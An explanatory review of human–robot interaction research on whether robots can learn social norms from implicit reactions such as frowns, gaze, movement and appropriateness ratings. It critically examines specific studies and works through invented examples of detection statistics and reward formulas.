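# Learning norms from implicit disapproval: how robots read faces, gaze, voices and brain signals

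## What implicit disapproval is and how a norm could be learned from it

Some researchers in human–robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with one another, want robots to learn how to behave from reactions that people show without meaning to teach. Someone who sees a robot do something out of place may frown, look away, step back, hesitate or answer more sharply than usual. A robot that detected this reaction and worked out its cause could learn the rules of a particular kitchen, ward or office that its programmers had never visited. Research groups have tried this with cameras, microphones and electrodes on the scalp. Much of this work aims to detect robots' mistakes, though, which are not quite the same as broken rules of conduct.

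A norm is an expectation, shared in a group, about what one should or should not do in a given setting, and people back it with approval and disapproval. Psychologists call this an injunctive norm, as distinct from a descriptive norm, which is what most people do. The two can differ. *The Use of Emotions to Infer Norms and Standards* (Hareli, Elkabetz and Hess, 2019) gives the example of a group whose members ought to help a friend who needs money but rarely do. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) distinguishes norms from mere regularities by their social consequences. A robot that only counted what people do would learn regularities, so it also needs people's reactions to find out whether they mind a behaviour.

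A norm violation is behaviour that breaks such an expectation, whether or not anything malfunctioned. For example, a delivery robot that rolls between two people in conversation violates a norm in many places, even if it is working exactly as designed. A technical failure is an error that comes from hardware, sensing or software, such as a robot arm dropping a cup in an empty kitchen, where it offends no one. The literature often doesn't separate the two. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) defines errors as actions not as intended, as judged by the people with a stake in the outcome, and its examples include both slipping on a banana peel and farting in public. This broad definition suits an engineer who wants to catch any kind of trouble, but it is less useful for a robot that has to find out which rule it broke.

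Implicit feedback is information about a robot's performance that comes from reactions people give without intending to teach. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) opens with examples of people scowling at robot vacuums and rebuking automatic doors. It contrasts such reactions with explicit teaching, where a person demonstrates the task or deliberately scores the robot's attempts. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort, since people scowl whether or not a machine is learning from it, but it also conveys much less information. Someone who says "Don't drive between people who are talking" tells the robot which act is wrong and gives some idea of how far the ban reaches, whereas a frown shows disapproval at most. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), a study where people taught a robot by demonstration, participants smiled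 and nodded after correct behaviour and frowned or averted their gaze after errors, but some were far more expressive than others and some gave conflicting signals.

Many of the people who could supply such feedback are bystanders, who see a robot's behaviour or feel its effects but are not its operator or teacher. They have no particular reason to instruct the robot, but they may notice what it cannot. Bremers and colleagues build their case on errors that other people recognise and the robot does not. They cite a diary study of everyday human errors in which 15.6% of the classifiable cases escaped the person responsible until somebody else caught them. Newcomers probably miss their own breaches of local custom especially often, because people who do not know a rule cannot check their actions against it.

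### How people learn rules from other people's anger

Children seem to use this kind of evidence very early. *Emotional Eavesdropping* (Repacholi and Meltzoff, 2007) tested whether 18-month-olds would change their behaviour after seeing one adult get angry at another. In the first experiment, 96 infants, each on a parent's lap, watched an experimenter do something simple with an odd object: pull a toy dumbbell apart, collapse a plastic cup, or press a recessed button with a stick to sound a buzzer. After two demonstrations, a second woman came in, watched a third, and reacted to the experimenter for about seven seconds, either angrily or in a flat tone, using words such as "infuriating" that infants of that age would not normally know. Her face then went neutral, and the infant got the object for 20 seconds. For a third of the infants, the angry woman left the room before they got the object.

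Over three objects, infants copied the action an average of 1.69 times when the angry woman stayed, 2.28 times when a neutral woman stayed, and 2.78 times when the angry woman had left. They also took nearly five seconds to touch the object when the angry woman stayed, compared with less than one second in the other two groups. In the second experiment, with 72 infants, the woman always stayed in the room, but the direction she faced varied. Infants copied the action an average of 1.67 times when she faced them after her anger, 2.33 times when she faced them after neutral talk, and 2.71 times when she turned her back after her anger.

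Repacholi and Meltzoff argue that the infants had not merely caught her bad mood. The infants' faces were no more negative during the anger than during the neutral talk, and a caught mood should have lasted after she left or turned away. The researchers leave open whether the infants thought she was angry about the action or about the object. The infants refused to touch the object in only 19 of 96 trials in the first experiment and 6 of 72 in the second, which suggests they thought she was angry about the action.

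The study is strong evidence that children learn from anger aimed at someone else, but weaker evidence that they learn norms. The infants readily performed the "forbidden" act once the angry woman could not see it, so they may have learned something closer to "she will be angry if she sees me do this". A robot that learned only to avoid frowns could likewise behave well only when it was in front of people. The woman's anger was also far from subtle. A coder rated her angry face −1.95 on average, on a scale whose lowest point was −2.

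Köster and Hepach's experiment comes closer to testing norms. They showed 11-month-olds cartoons in which two characters performed the same arbitrary action and a third either copied them or did something different. The pair then welcomed or shunned the third character. The infants' pupils widened more when the pair shunned a character who had copied them or welcomed one who had not, which Köster and Hepach interpreted as surprise. Looking times, their other measure, did not show this pattern.

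Adults can also state the rule, which is more demanding. In *Emotions as signals of normative conduct* (2013), Hareli, Moran-Amir and colleagues showed people three photographs of an invented tea ceremony. Two members of the group drank in one way while the others looked on neutrally. A third drank differently, and the onlookers now looked angry, sad or neutral again. Participants then had to say what another guest would do to act in the spirit of the group. Hareli and colleagues report in a later chapter that 26 of 41 people (63%) identified the norm correctly after anger, 11 of 38 (29%) after sadness and 10 of 39 (26%) after neutral faces. Participants had found the sad faces less intense than the angry ones, which might have explained the gap, but the gap remained when the researchers left out everyone who had seen no emotion in the faces.

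Their explanation draws on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event. Sadness goes with judging that something unwelcome has happened, and anger with judging that it also broke the rules. An observer who knows this, even tacitly, can work backwards from the face to the evaluation, which Hareli and colleagues call reverse engineering. *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* (Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess, 2015) supports this idea with a larger repeat of the tea ceremony study, run with 1,135 people in four countries. The more anger participants saw in the onlookers, the more often they worked out the norm. The more sadness they saw, the more they suspected that some norm had been broken, but they were no better at naming it. Learning was still patchy, and its average across the three expressions was below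 one half in every country.

Both tea studies used a whole group's reaction, but Heerdink, Koning and colleagues (2019), in *Emotions as guardians of group norms*, looked at what people infer from a single person's anger or disgust. In the simplest of their three main studies, 399 people imagined walking past a company where two strangers, Ben and Tom, were talking about something Ben had done that morning. Participants never learned what it was. Some read that Tom expressed strong anger about it, some that he expressed strong disgust, and the rest read nothing about his feelings. They rated how inappropriate Ben's behaviour had been on a five-point scale, and the averages were 3.27 after anger, 3.40 after disgust and 2.30 with no emotion.

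Heerdink and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people link anger to unfairness and harm, and disgust to impurity. People did so in all three studies, but in this one the difference was tiny. A stranger's face was good evidence that the behaviour was wrong, but very poor evidence of which kind of wrong it was. Tom's expression accounted for about 27% of the variation in how wrong people thought the behaviour was, and 0.4% of the variation in which kind of wrong they thought it was.

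### From a frown to a rule

The delivery robot rolls between two people talking in a corridor, and one of them frowns. To learn a norm from this, the robot has to detect the reaction, attribute it to an event, interpret it as disapproval of a breach, and generalise from one event to a rule.

Cameras help robots detect disapproval, but some people show very little of it, and others look stern when nothing is wrong. Human observers make mistakes here too. The four-country tea study deliberately used expressions of medium strength, and the less anger participants saw in them, the less they had to learn from.

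Attribution means working out which event, if any, the person is reacting to. A frown may be a response to a phone message or to the other speaker's last remark. Bremers and colleagues point out that faces also move because of bright light, a sneeze or a yawn. Even if the robot did cause the frown, the person may be reacting to its route, its speed, its noise, or something it did a minute earlier. *REACT* (2024), which contributes two datasets of people's reactions to robots, reports preliminary evidence that the history of an interaction matters for interpreting any single reaction. Attribution was easy in the tea photographs because only one thing changed and everyone was looking at it. Even there, when the onlookers looked sad or neutral, participants did markedly better if the group's custom was the more eye-catching one of holding the cup with both hands. When the onlookers looked angry,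 the difference was small and not statistically reliable.

Learning norms requires more interpretation of people's reactions than detecting mistakes does. A person may react to a robot with surprise, worry, amusement or unease even when it has broken no norm. Bremers and colleagues advise researchers to treat social cues as signals that correlate with failures, without trying to find a meaning in the cues themselves. This is sensible engineering advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the tea ceremony, where anger worked better than sadness because observers took it to mean something more specific. A program that only correlates faces with outcomes can't learn anything about norms that isn't already in the outcomes.

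The learner must then work out which rule was broken. One frown in a corridor is compatible with "don't pass between people who are talking", "keep a metre away from everyone", "don't use this corridor" and "stay clear of this man". People do generalise from single reactions. In *Affective observation guides expectations about others' emotional reactions to unfamiliar action outcomes*, Ganzetti, McEllin and colleagues (2025) showed 24 participants a person handling two objects and then an observer's angry or neutral face. A new person performed the same action, and participants chose the face they expected from a new observer. For strange actions, such as putting a stick in a balloon, they expected anger 76.6% of the time if the first observer had been angry and 42.7% if the first had been neutral. For familiar ones, such as peeling potatoes, the figures were 42.3% and 13.4%. Seeing an angry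 face made participants more likely to expect anger for both kinds of action, but they expected it more than half the time only when the action was strange.

### How much one detected reaction is worth

A robot can use reactions in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a number called the reward. A designer can make a frown lower the reward directly. The other is to train a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, here stretches of video into "disapproval" and "no disapproval". A classifier learns from labelled examples, and the labels researchers treat as correct are called the ground truth. For norms, the ideal ground truth would be whether the group had a certain rule and the robot broke it. Recordings don't contain that information, so researchers use something they can record instead: a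 fault they planned, money a participant lost, or a rating of comfort or of how fitting the behaviour was. Every score they publish therefore measures agreement with that substitute.

An invented example makes the usual scores easier to understand. Suppose a robot's day divides into 10,000 moments, and 200 of them (2%) contain a norm violation. People react visibly to half of the violations, and the detector catches all 100 reactions. It also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,800 moments, or 490 times, because someone yawned or read a bad email.

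Recall is the share of real violations that the detector finds, here 100 of 200, or 50%. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, here 100 of 590, or about 17%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either of them is low. Here it is about 0.25. Accuracy, the share of all moments sorted correctly, is 94%, but a detector that never reported a violation would score 98%.

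Bayes' rule, which states how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, gives the precision directly. Write V for a violation and D for a detected reaction:

P(V | D) = P(D | V) × P(V) / [P(D | V) × P(V) + P(D | not V) × P(not V)]

= (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.01 / 0.059 ≈ 0.17

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before any reaction, the odds of a violation are 1 to 49. A detected reaction is ten times as likely when there is a violation as when there is none (0.5 against 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by ten, giving 10 to 49. An independent reaction from a second person multiplies them by ten again, giving 100 to 49. The table shows the chance that a violation took place when everyone present reacts, for different starting rates.

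| Moments that contain a violation | One person reacts | Two people react | Three people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | over 99% |

The bottom row deserves some suspicion because an experimenter who wants enough data will make the robot misbehave often, perhaps in half of the trials. If a detector's detections are right 91% of the time in such an experiment, the same detector's will be right only 17% of the time in a corridor where violations are rare. The rate at which people react is also an assumption in my example. Researchers have measured it with real robots, and a lower rate would reduce every figure in the table.

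Ganzetti and colleagues' participants behaved roughly as this arithmetic predicts. Based on the group averages, one angry face multiplied the odds of expecting anger by about 4.4 for strange actions and 4.7 for familiar ones. The face was nearly equally strong evidence in both cases, but participants' initial expectations differed.

The columns for two and three people depend heavily on the assumption that people react independently. People in a corridor see each other's faces, hear the same slammed door and squint at the same low sun. If the second person frowns only because the first did, the second frown adds no evidence and the figure stays at 17%. A blank face is also evidence, so when two people are present and only one reacts, the chance of a violation falls from 17% to about 10%.

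However, a robot does not have to decide from one moment, since a norm covers a kind of act and the robot will probably repeat the act. At the invented rates, a robot that passes between talking people on 20 separate occasions would get about ten reactions if this breaks a norm and about one if it does not, a difference that is easy to detect. But repetition removes only the errors that vary from one occasion to the next. If the robot's whining motor makes people wince wherever it goes, the robot will count the winces as reactions to whatever it is doing, and 20 passes will make it more confident in the wrong rule.

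## Gaze and movement: robots that adjust to people's unease

When two people stop to talk, they settle how far apart to stand and how often to make eye contact, mostly without noticing. In *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2008) wanted a robot to make the same adjustments. They used Robovie II, a wheeled humanoid from the Japanese research institute ATR. A program measured how much a person moved and how long they looked at the robot, and adjusted the robot's behavior accordingly.

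The program could adjust six settings. Three were distances, named after zones around the human body that the anthropologist Edward Hall defined in the 1960s. Intimate distance reaches to about 45 centimetres, personal distance to about 1.2 metres and social distance to about 3.6 metres. Robovie II had a separate setting for each, since a hug and a chat happen at different distances. The other three settings were how much of the time the robot met the person's gaze, how long it waited between speaking and gesturing, and how fast it moved.

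The program scored each interaction with a reward:

R = −0.2 × (movement in millimetres) + 500 × (share of the time spent looking at the robot)

The first term is based on the idea that people who feel crowded shift about or step back, and the second on the idea that people who feel at ease look at whoever is talking to them. The table shows R for five invented people.

| Person | Movement | Time looking at the robot | R |
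|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and attentive | 50 mm | 90% | 440 |
| Steps back and looks away | 600 mm | 40% | 80 |
| At ease, glances around the room | 50 mm | 70% | 340 |
| Backs off with eyes fixed on the robot | 600 mm | 100% | 380 |
| Freezes and stares | 0 mm | 100% | 500 |

The first two rows get the scores the designers would want, but the other three don't. Ten percentage points more time looking at the robot counts as much as 250 mm of movement, so someone who backs away while watching the robot warily gives it a higher score than someone relaxed enough to look around. A person who stands frozen and stares at the robot the whole time gives it the highest possible score.

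To raise R, the program used policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which tries small changes to the settings to find out which way to move them. In each trial it raised, lowered or kept each of the six settings at random. After ten trials it compared the average rewards for the raised, lowered and unchanged versions of each setting, moved the setting towards the version with the highest average, and started another ten trials from the new settings.

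Ten trials are few for six settings, because each version of a setting gets only about three of them. If the person looks out of the window for a third of one trial, R falls by about 167 points in that trial, which lowers an average over three trials by about 56. The program will count that drop against every change it was trying in that trial. This is the same attribution problem as in the corridor, with six possible causes inside the robot and any number outside it.

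Fifteen people took part, and the researchers analysed results from 12. The intimate distance ended in the acceptable range for 8 of the 12, the personal distance for 7 and the social distance for 10. But the change from start to finish was not statistically significant. If the program began with distances that suit most people, it could have reached these figures without learning anything. A study of 12 people could also easily miss a modest improvement.

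The failures are more informative. Three people neither moved nor looked away, but told the experimenter that they were uncomfortable. Their rewards would have been high whatever the robot did, so comparing them could not have shown which behavior was better. Another person stared more when the robot moved too fast. For this person, the second term of the formula had the wrong sign, and a program that followed it would have made the robot even faster.

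Robovie II adapted to one person at a time, with that person's comfort as the ground truth. Norms also shape personal distance, but the robot could not distinguish a shared expectation from a private preference.

### People also look at a robot because something is wrong

Like the person who stared at Robovie II, people in *Gaze Detection and Analysis for Initiating Joint Activity in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) looked at a robot unexpectedly. They were doing assembly work alongside a factory robot, and they looked at it when it made errors or fell behind. One participant said the robot had been surprisingly slow. Another had noticed that the robot kept pace with them, guessed that a camera was responsible, and looked at it to see what would happen. In fact, a hidden operator was timing the robot. Robovie II's formula would have counted both looks as signs of comfort.

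*Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* describes similar cases from people who were teaching a robot to dance. One participant glanced away less while the robot moved a limb it had got wrong earlier, presumably to check on it. Another looked away the whole time the robot was moving a limb correctly. A third frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and frowned again, then told the robot it had danced correctly.

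Where people look may be a better guide than how much they look. Aronson and Admoni (2018), in *Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, recorded the gaze of 24 people who used a joystick to make a robot arm spear food on a plate. When all went well, people looked almost only at the tip of the tool or at the food. When the arm's elbow was about to get in the way, they looked at the elbow. When the arm blocked their view, they moved their heads, which they otherwise held remarkably still, to see past it. Each pattern occurred at least five times in the recordings.

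Aronson and Admoni proposed that a robot should learn what normal gaze looks like during a task and treat departures from it as a sign of trouble. They argued that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone collect examples of each problem, but examples of normal operation are plentiful. Unlike a frown, gaze also helps the robot locate the problem, because a person who stares at its elbow shows it which joint to fix.

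Unusual gaze shows only that something unusual is happening, which limits the idea. Aronson and Admoni give the example of a friend in the hallway who interrupts the person working with the robot. They suggest that the robot should simply pause, which is sensible because a needless pause does little harm. It would be a mistake for the robot to learn that its last action was wrong. They offered case studies and a design, but no tested detector. Their *Eye Gaze for Assistive Manipulation* (2020) took the proposal further, with a robot that avoids risky behaviour when the user's gaze suggests that they think there is a problem.

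*Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025) tested classifiers that detect a robot's failures from people's gaze. Twenty-six people wearing eye-tracking glasses each solved four tangram puzzles with a robot. In each puzzle, the robot placed four of the seven pieces and deliberately failed with one of them. In half of the puzzles it froze for 15 seconds while holding the piece, and in the other half it put the piece in the wrong place, paused and then corrected itself. The researchers trained the classifiers on measures such as how often people shifted their gaze and how likely they were to look at each part of the scene, then tested them on people whose data wasn't used in training.

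From the first five seconds of a failure, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time for the freezes and 80% for the misplaced pieces. However, each participant supplied 12 successful placements and two failures of each kind. At that 12-to-2 ratio, a program that never reported a failure would be right 86% of the time. Recall is more impressive, at about 94% for freezes and 90% for misplaced pieces.

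But this test gave the program the start time of each failure, which a working robot would not have. When Tabatabaei and colleagues instead moved a window along the recording one second at a time, the best accuracy fell to about 60%. The classifier that caught the most failures was right less than half the time overall, so it must have raised many false alarms. The labels also marked planned technical failures rather than broken norms.

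Movement, the other half of Robovie II's reward, can also be misleading. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) compared people who worked around mobile robots at two sites. People at one site moved more smoothly and directly, which looks like comfort, but reported significantly more discomfort. The researchers suspect the robot's size was part of the reason, though the sites also differed in other ways. People tended to give way to the larger robot, but they ignored the smaller one and reached around it, and it then got stuck near the places they needed to reach.

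### Asking pedestrians what was appropriate

A robot that drives among pedestrians has less information about people's reactions than one that holds a conversation, because an encounter is over in seconds and the person may never face the robot. In *PARSNiP*, Zhou, Vroon and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this situation. They asked people how appropriate the robot's behaviour had been, which is closer to a judgement about norms than a comfort rating is.

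Thirty people each walked eight times along a path taped on the floor, 7.5 metres long and 1.2 metres wide. Earlier trials had shown that narrow paths provoke richer reactions than open spaces. The participants shared the path with a Husky, a four-wheeled robot about 90 centimetres long, which an operator drove through staged encounters. The robot blocked the person's way, squeezed them to one side, swerved towards them, stopped right in front of them or suddenly accelerated. In one encounter it just stood still.

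Afterwards the participants watched the recordings in two-second clips, 922 in all. They rated the robot's behaviour in each clip from −3 (completely inappropriate) to 3 (completely appropriate), as well as how positive, excited and attentive they had felt. When they rated the behaviour below 3, they picked reasons from a list. They picked blocking the path 173 times, squeezing the space 112 times and sudden changes 110 times. Reactions differed a good deal between people. Three seemed disoriented and uncomfortable even when the robot stood still, and one remained positive whatever it did.

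Zhou and colleagues grouped the seven ratings into two classes, −3 to 1 and 2 to 3, because this split gave classes of similar size that the models could separate about equally well. The lower class therefore includes clips that people found neutral or even slightly appropriate as well as those they found completely inappropriate. A robot using this detector would learn that someone thought its behaviour less than clearly appropriate, which is much weaker evidence than a sign that it had broken a norm.

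The models were right 63% of the time when they used only how the person and the robot had moved. This was slightly better than always choosing the upper class, which would have been right about 56% of the time, judging by the precision and recall that Zhou and colleagues report.

Accuracy rose to 68% when the researchers added estimates of the person's emotion and attention. The models that produced these estimates were right only 69% to 73% of the time. They used only the same movement data, so the improvement suggests that estimating emotion is a useful intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the estimates with participants' own reports of their emotion and attention, accuracy rose to 79%.

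A robot that read people better might close part of the gap between 68% and 79%. Zhou and colleagues call the higher figure an upper bound on the usefulness of emotion and attention, and there are reasons to think that a robot would stay well below it. The same person rated their own feelings and the robot's behaviour for each clip, in the same questionnaire. Someone who remembered an encounter with annoyance could give it low ratings on both scales, even if they had shown no annoyance at the time for a camera to detect. Even with people's own account of their feelings, the models were wrong about one clip in five.

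The tests may also overstate how well the models work. The researchers divided the clips into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four. If clips of one person fell into several parts, the models could benefit from having trained on that person's habits, which would not be possible when a robot meets a stranger. The camera also stood on a table at the end of the path, where it had a clearer view of the whole body than a robot would have up close.

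Perceived appropriateness is still the closest to a norm violation among the labels in these studies, because calling behaviour inappropriate, unlike calling it uncomfortable, appeals to a standard. But each participant applied their own standard to an encounter that only they had experienced, so one person's rating doesn't show that anyone else would agree. To find a norm, a researcher would have to look for behaviour that most of the 30 participants rated low for appropriateness.

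### Faces against positions

Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) measured how much better a robot could read pedestrians by looking at their faces in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*. They had 60 people follow a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality. The robot headed sensibly for its destination for 40 seconds at a time, then either spun in place or drove the wrong way for 20 seconds. The simulation paused at intervals so that participants could rate from 1 to 5 how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. Such immediate ratings are difficult to collect in a real corridor.

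They then asked 100 other people to guess these ratings for 120 eight-second excerpts. Some judges saw only an animated face that copied the follower's expressions, some saw only a moving map, and others saw both. The map showed the robot, the follower, nearby people and obstacles, the destination and an arrow for the direction of the follower's gaze. The researchers gave the same information to several models. A random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, generally did best. The table shows the average difference between the guessed and true competence ratings.

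| Average error in points, competence | Face only | Map only | Face and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 1.74 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Random forest | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Random guessing | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.81 |

People who saw only the face guessed no better than chance. Adding the face to the map lowered people's average error in guessing intentions from 1.19 to 1.07, but made no reliable difference for competence or surprise. The face helped the random forest slightly with competence and not at all with intentions or surprise.

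This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn norms from frowns, but the setup made facial expressions hard to read. The headset recorded the eyes and lips, so it may have missed a lowered brow, and the judges saw a computer-drawn copy of what it did record. The map also shows what the robot did as well as how people reacted spatially, and a robot that spins on the spot looks incompetent whether or not the follower reacts. Much of what the models learned was probably which behaviour people dislike, rather than how people show their dislike.

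The models had higher F1 scores than the judges at predicting the exact five-point ratings, whichever information they had. They also had lower average error and higher accuracy, except on intentions when both models and judges had the face and the map. Zhang and colleagues looked at the excerpts where models and judges differed most. The random forest tended to do better when the robot did one thing throughout with small deviations, while the judges tended to do better when the robot switched behaviour partway or people reacted in unusual ways, such as getting in its way. The cases where the judges did better are the ones that matter for learning a new norm, because a model trained on past examples has seen few like them.

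Neither the judges nor the models were good at predicting exact ratings. When Zhang and colleagues asked only whether the robot had done poorly, the judges' F1 rose to 0.69 for competence and intentions and 0.64 for surprise. The models, tested on people who weren't in their training data, averaged 0.62 on this easier question, compared with 0.25 on the five-point scale.

The team also took a real robot to two indoor spaces at Yale University and recruited 45 passers-by to follow it. They left out facial data, partly because the robot often couldn't see people's faces. A model trained on data from the warehouse simulation reached an F1 of 0.56 for competence on the real data, and one trained on the real data reached 0.61. Results varied widely from person to person. The researchers advise robot builders to focus on tracking where people are and how they stand before trying to read their expressions.

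### Navigation research in 2026

Recent work has mostly followed that advice, and so has moved away from disapproval. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) describes gait, gestures and gaze direction as cues to what people intend to do. *HumAIN* (2026) uses whole-body pose in a similar way. During training, a "teacher" model receives detailed data about people's poses, and a "student" model learns to plan similar paths from camera images alone. The researchers report social compliance 29.8% better on average than that of rival methods, but say the system is not yet robust enough for unrestricted use and still has difficulty with crowds and unexpected behaviour. A robot that sees someone lean to the left can leave room on that side, but it does not learn from this whether the person minded how the last robot passed them.

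Other researchers predict unease from the robot's own motion. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 people walk towards a robot in a hallway while an operator drove it at 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second. Participants rated their comfort from 1 to 5. Comfort rose steeply as the closest distance between person and robot passed about half a metre, near the edge of Hall's intimate zone, and then levelled off. It depended less on this distance than on how soon the two would have collided if both had kept going.

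Jafari and colleagues combined six such measures into a predictor that was right in 66% of encounters. But people were comfortable in 95 of the 145 encounters, so always predicting "comfortable" would have been right in 65.5%. When their predictor predicted discomfort, it was right 32 times out of 63. They also tested it on the same data they used to build it, as they acknowledge, so it would probably do worse on new people.

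In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) returned to the warehouse data to ask what the robot should change. A model that only learns correlations might find that people who rate the robot highly stand close to it, but moving closer to people would not make them think better of the robot. The researchers therefore drew a diagram of causes and effects by hand and used the data only to estimate the probabilities. In the diagram, the robot's turning and its progress towards the goal affect people's opinion of it, and that opinion affects how the follower moves.

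This model didn't use faces, other pedestrians or obstacles, but it outperformed a random forest that did, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.73 for competence and 0.75 against 0.71 for clear intentions. When it predicted a poor rating, a program searched for the smallest change in the robot's motion that should lead to a good one. In ten scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, online viewers rated the robot's competence at 1.96 out of 5 for the original motion and 3.59 for the altered motion. The viewers watched from above and guessed what the follower thought, and the follower in the video kept reacting to the original motion. In one of the 20 scenes the researchers tested, the altered path led towards a wall.

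Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, put a version of this model on a real robot that patrolled the corridors around their laboratory. They removed the part that described the follower's movement, so people's reactions played no role while the robot drove. If the model predicted that a planned movement would look incompetent, the robot chose another. This helped around obstacles, where the predicted chance of seeming competent rose from 74% to 88%. Results at corners were mixed, as the robot stopped less but took a less direct path. Straight runs got slightly worse. The robot sometimes drove close to or towards walls, because the model had no information about them.

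The robot was thus relying on opinions that 60 people had formed of a different robot in a simulated warehouse. Those opinions may be enough to stop it from hesitating at a corner. But if people in these corridors had disliked something the warehouse followers never experienced, such as a robot waiting outside an office door, the robot could not have detected it.

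## Facial reactions: the EMPATHIC experiments

A robot that relies on opinions gathered elsewhere can't find out that the people in front of it dislike something new. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, by Yuchen Cui, Qiping Zhang and four colleagues, describes a way for a robot to learn this from people's faces. First, a program learns how people's faces react when an agent (a program or robot that acts) does things they want or don't want. Then another agent, which doesn't know which outcomes are good, uses that program to learn this from the faces of whoever is watching.

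To train the program, the researchers had to know what each viewer wanted, so they tied the viewers' pay to the agent's success. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched Robotaxi, a cartoon bus on an eight-by-eight grid. The bus earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips and spent all of it leasing the bus for three sessions at $4 each, so their take-home pay depended on how the bus performed.

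Other design details encouraged people to react. Participants chose their own vehicle, although the choice changed only its appearance. The taxi headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random and sometimes changed course halfway. The researchers told participants they were recording reactions "for research purposes" and did not ask them to teach.

### From a face to a reward

OpenFace, a free program for analysing faces, processed the video at 30 frames per second. It estimated the position of the head and the strength of each facial action unit, a coded movement of one facial muscle or muscle group, such as lowering the brows. The researchers also measured how quickly the head moved back and forth, which helps to detect nods and shakes.

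A neural network took these measurements over a window of time and gave a probability to each of the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5. During training, the researchers adjusted it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −log p(correct reward) − λ₁ log p(correct sign) + λ₂ (error in predicting gestures)

The first term penalises the network for giving the true reward a low probability. The second penalises it again if it confuses gains with losses, and the best version gave this term twice the weight of the others. The third penalises it for failing to predict the frowns, nods, eye-rolls and other gestures that two of the researchers had marked by hand. The third term helped, but the network beat chance without it.

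Frowns and nods typically began about a second and a half after an event. Across all gestures, reactions ranged from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. The early reactions presumably occurred because people could see a crash coming. The best version of the network used a time window that started at the event and ran forward, so its output was always delayed.

Cui and colleagues found that smiles were very common but hardly distinguished good events from bad ones. They point out that several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. The gestures after a $1 loss also looked much like those after a $5 loss.

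The researchers left the game itself out of the network's input so that the same network would work for reactions to a different task, but this left it with no information for telling whether a frown had another cause.

### From a reward to a belief

An agent that doesn't know what the objects are worth can consider every possibility. Three rewards can be assigned to three kinds of object in six ways, and the agent starts by treating all six as equally likely. After each event it updates its belief:

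P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here m is one of the six assignments, which the researchers call reward rankings; q is the reward event, such as hitting a parked car; and x is the viewer's reaction. P(m) is the agent's belief in the ranking before the event. P(q | x, m) is the probability the network assigns, given the reaction, to the reward the object would carry under that ranking. P(m | q, x) is the updated belief. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent then scales the six results to add up to 1.

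In an invented example, the taxi hits a parked car, and from the viewer's face the network assigns probabilities of 0.2 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.5 to −5. Then the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network assigns the same values probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

| Passenger, roadblock, parked car | Belief at the start | After the parked car | After the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, −1, −5 (true) | 17% | 25% | 41% |
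| +6, −5, −1 | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| −1, +6, −5 | 17% | 25% | 17% |
| −5, +6, −1 | 17% | 15% | 6% |
| −1, −5, +6 | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| −5, −1, +6 | 17% | 10% | 4% |

The true ranking is now the most probable, so the taxi treats it as correct and heads for passengers. The taxi has not yet learned whether roadblocks or parked cars are worse, but it can look for passengers without that information.

Multiplying the network's probabilities in this way works only if the three kinds of event were about equally common in training. If crashes had been much more common, the network would have given "crash" a higher probability whatever the face looked like. Robotaxi chose its targets at random, which probably kept their numbers similar. In a real corridor, where violations are rare, the designer would have to correct for the imbalance.

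Of the starting beliefs the researchers tried, the hardest for the agent to recover from was one that gave 90% probability to a ranking that put passengers first but swapped the two penalties. This fits the finding that people's faces looked similar after small and large losses.

### How well the faces predicted rewards

Before designing the network, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each watched a shortened episode from every participant, with coloured masks hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object by reward. They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0.

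The authors' mean tau was .209, which means they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. The best scored .569, or 78%, and was the only one who reliably beat chance. The worst scored −.176, or 41%. The authors had designed the experiment and knew which rewards were possible, so their modest scores suggest that most of the faces contained little usable information.

The network ranked the rewards significantly better than chance on episodes left out of its training. But these episodes came from the same 17 people, so the test did not show whether the network would work on new people. On the episodes that the researchers had watched, the network mostly did poorly with the same participants as the researchers did.

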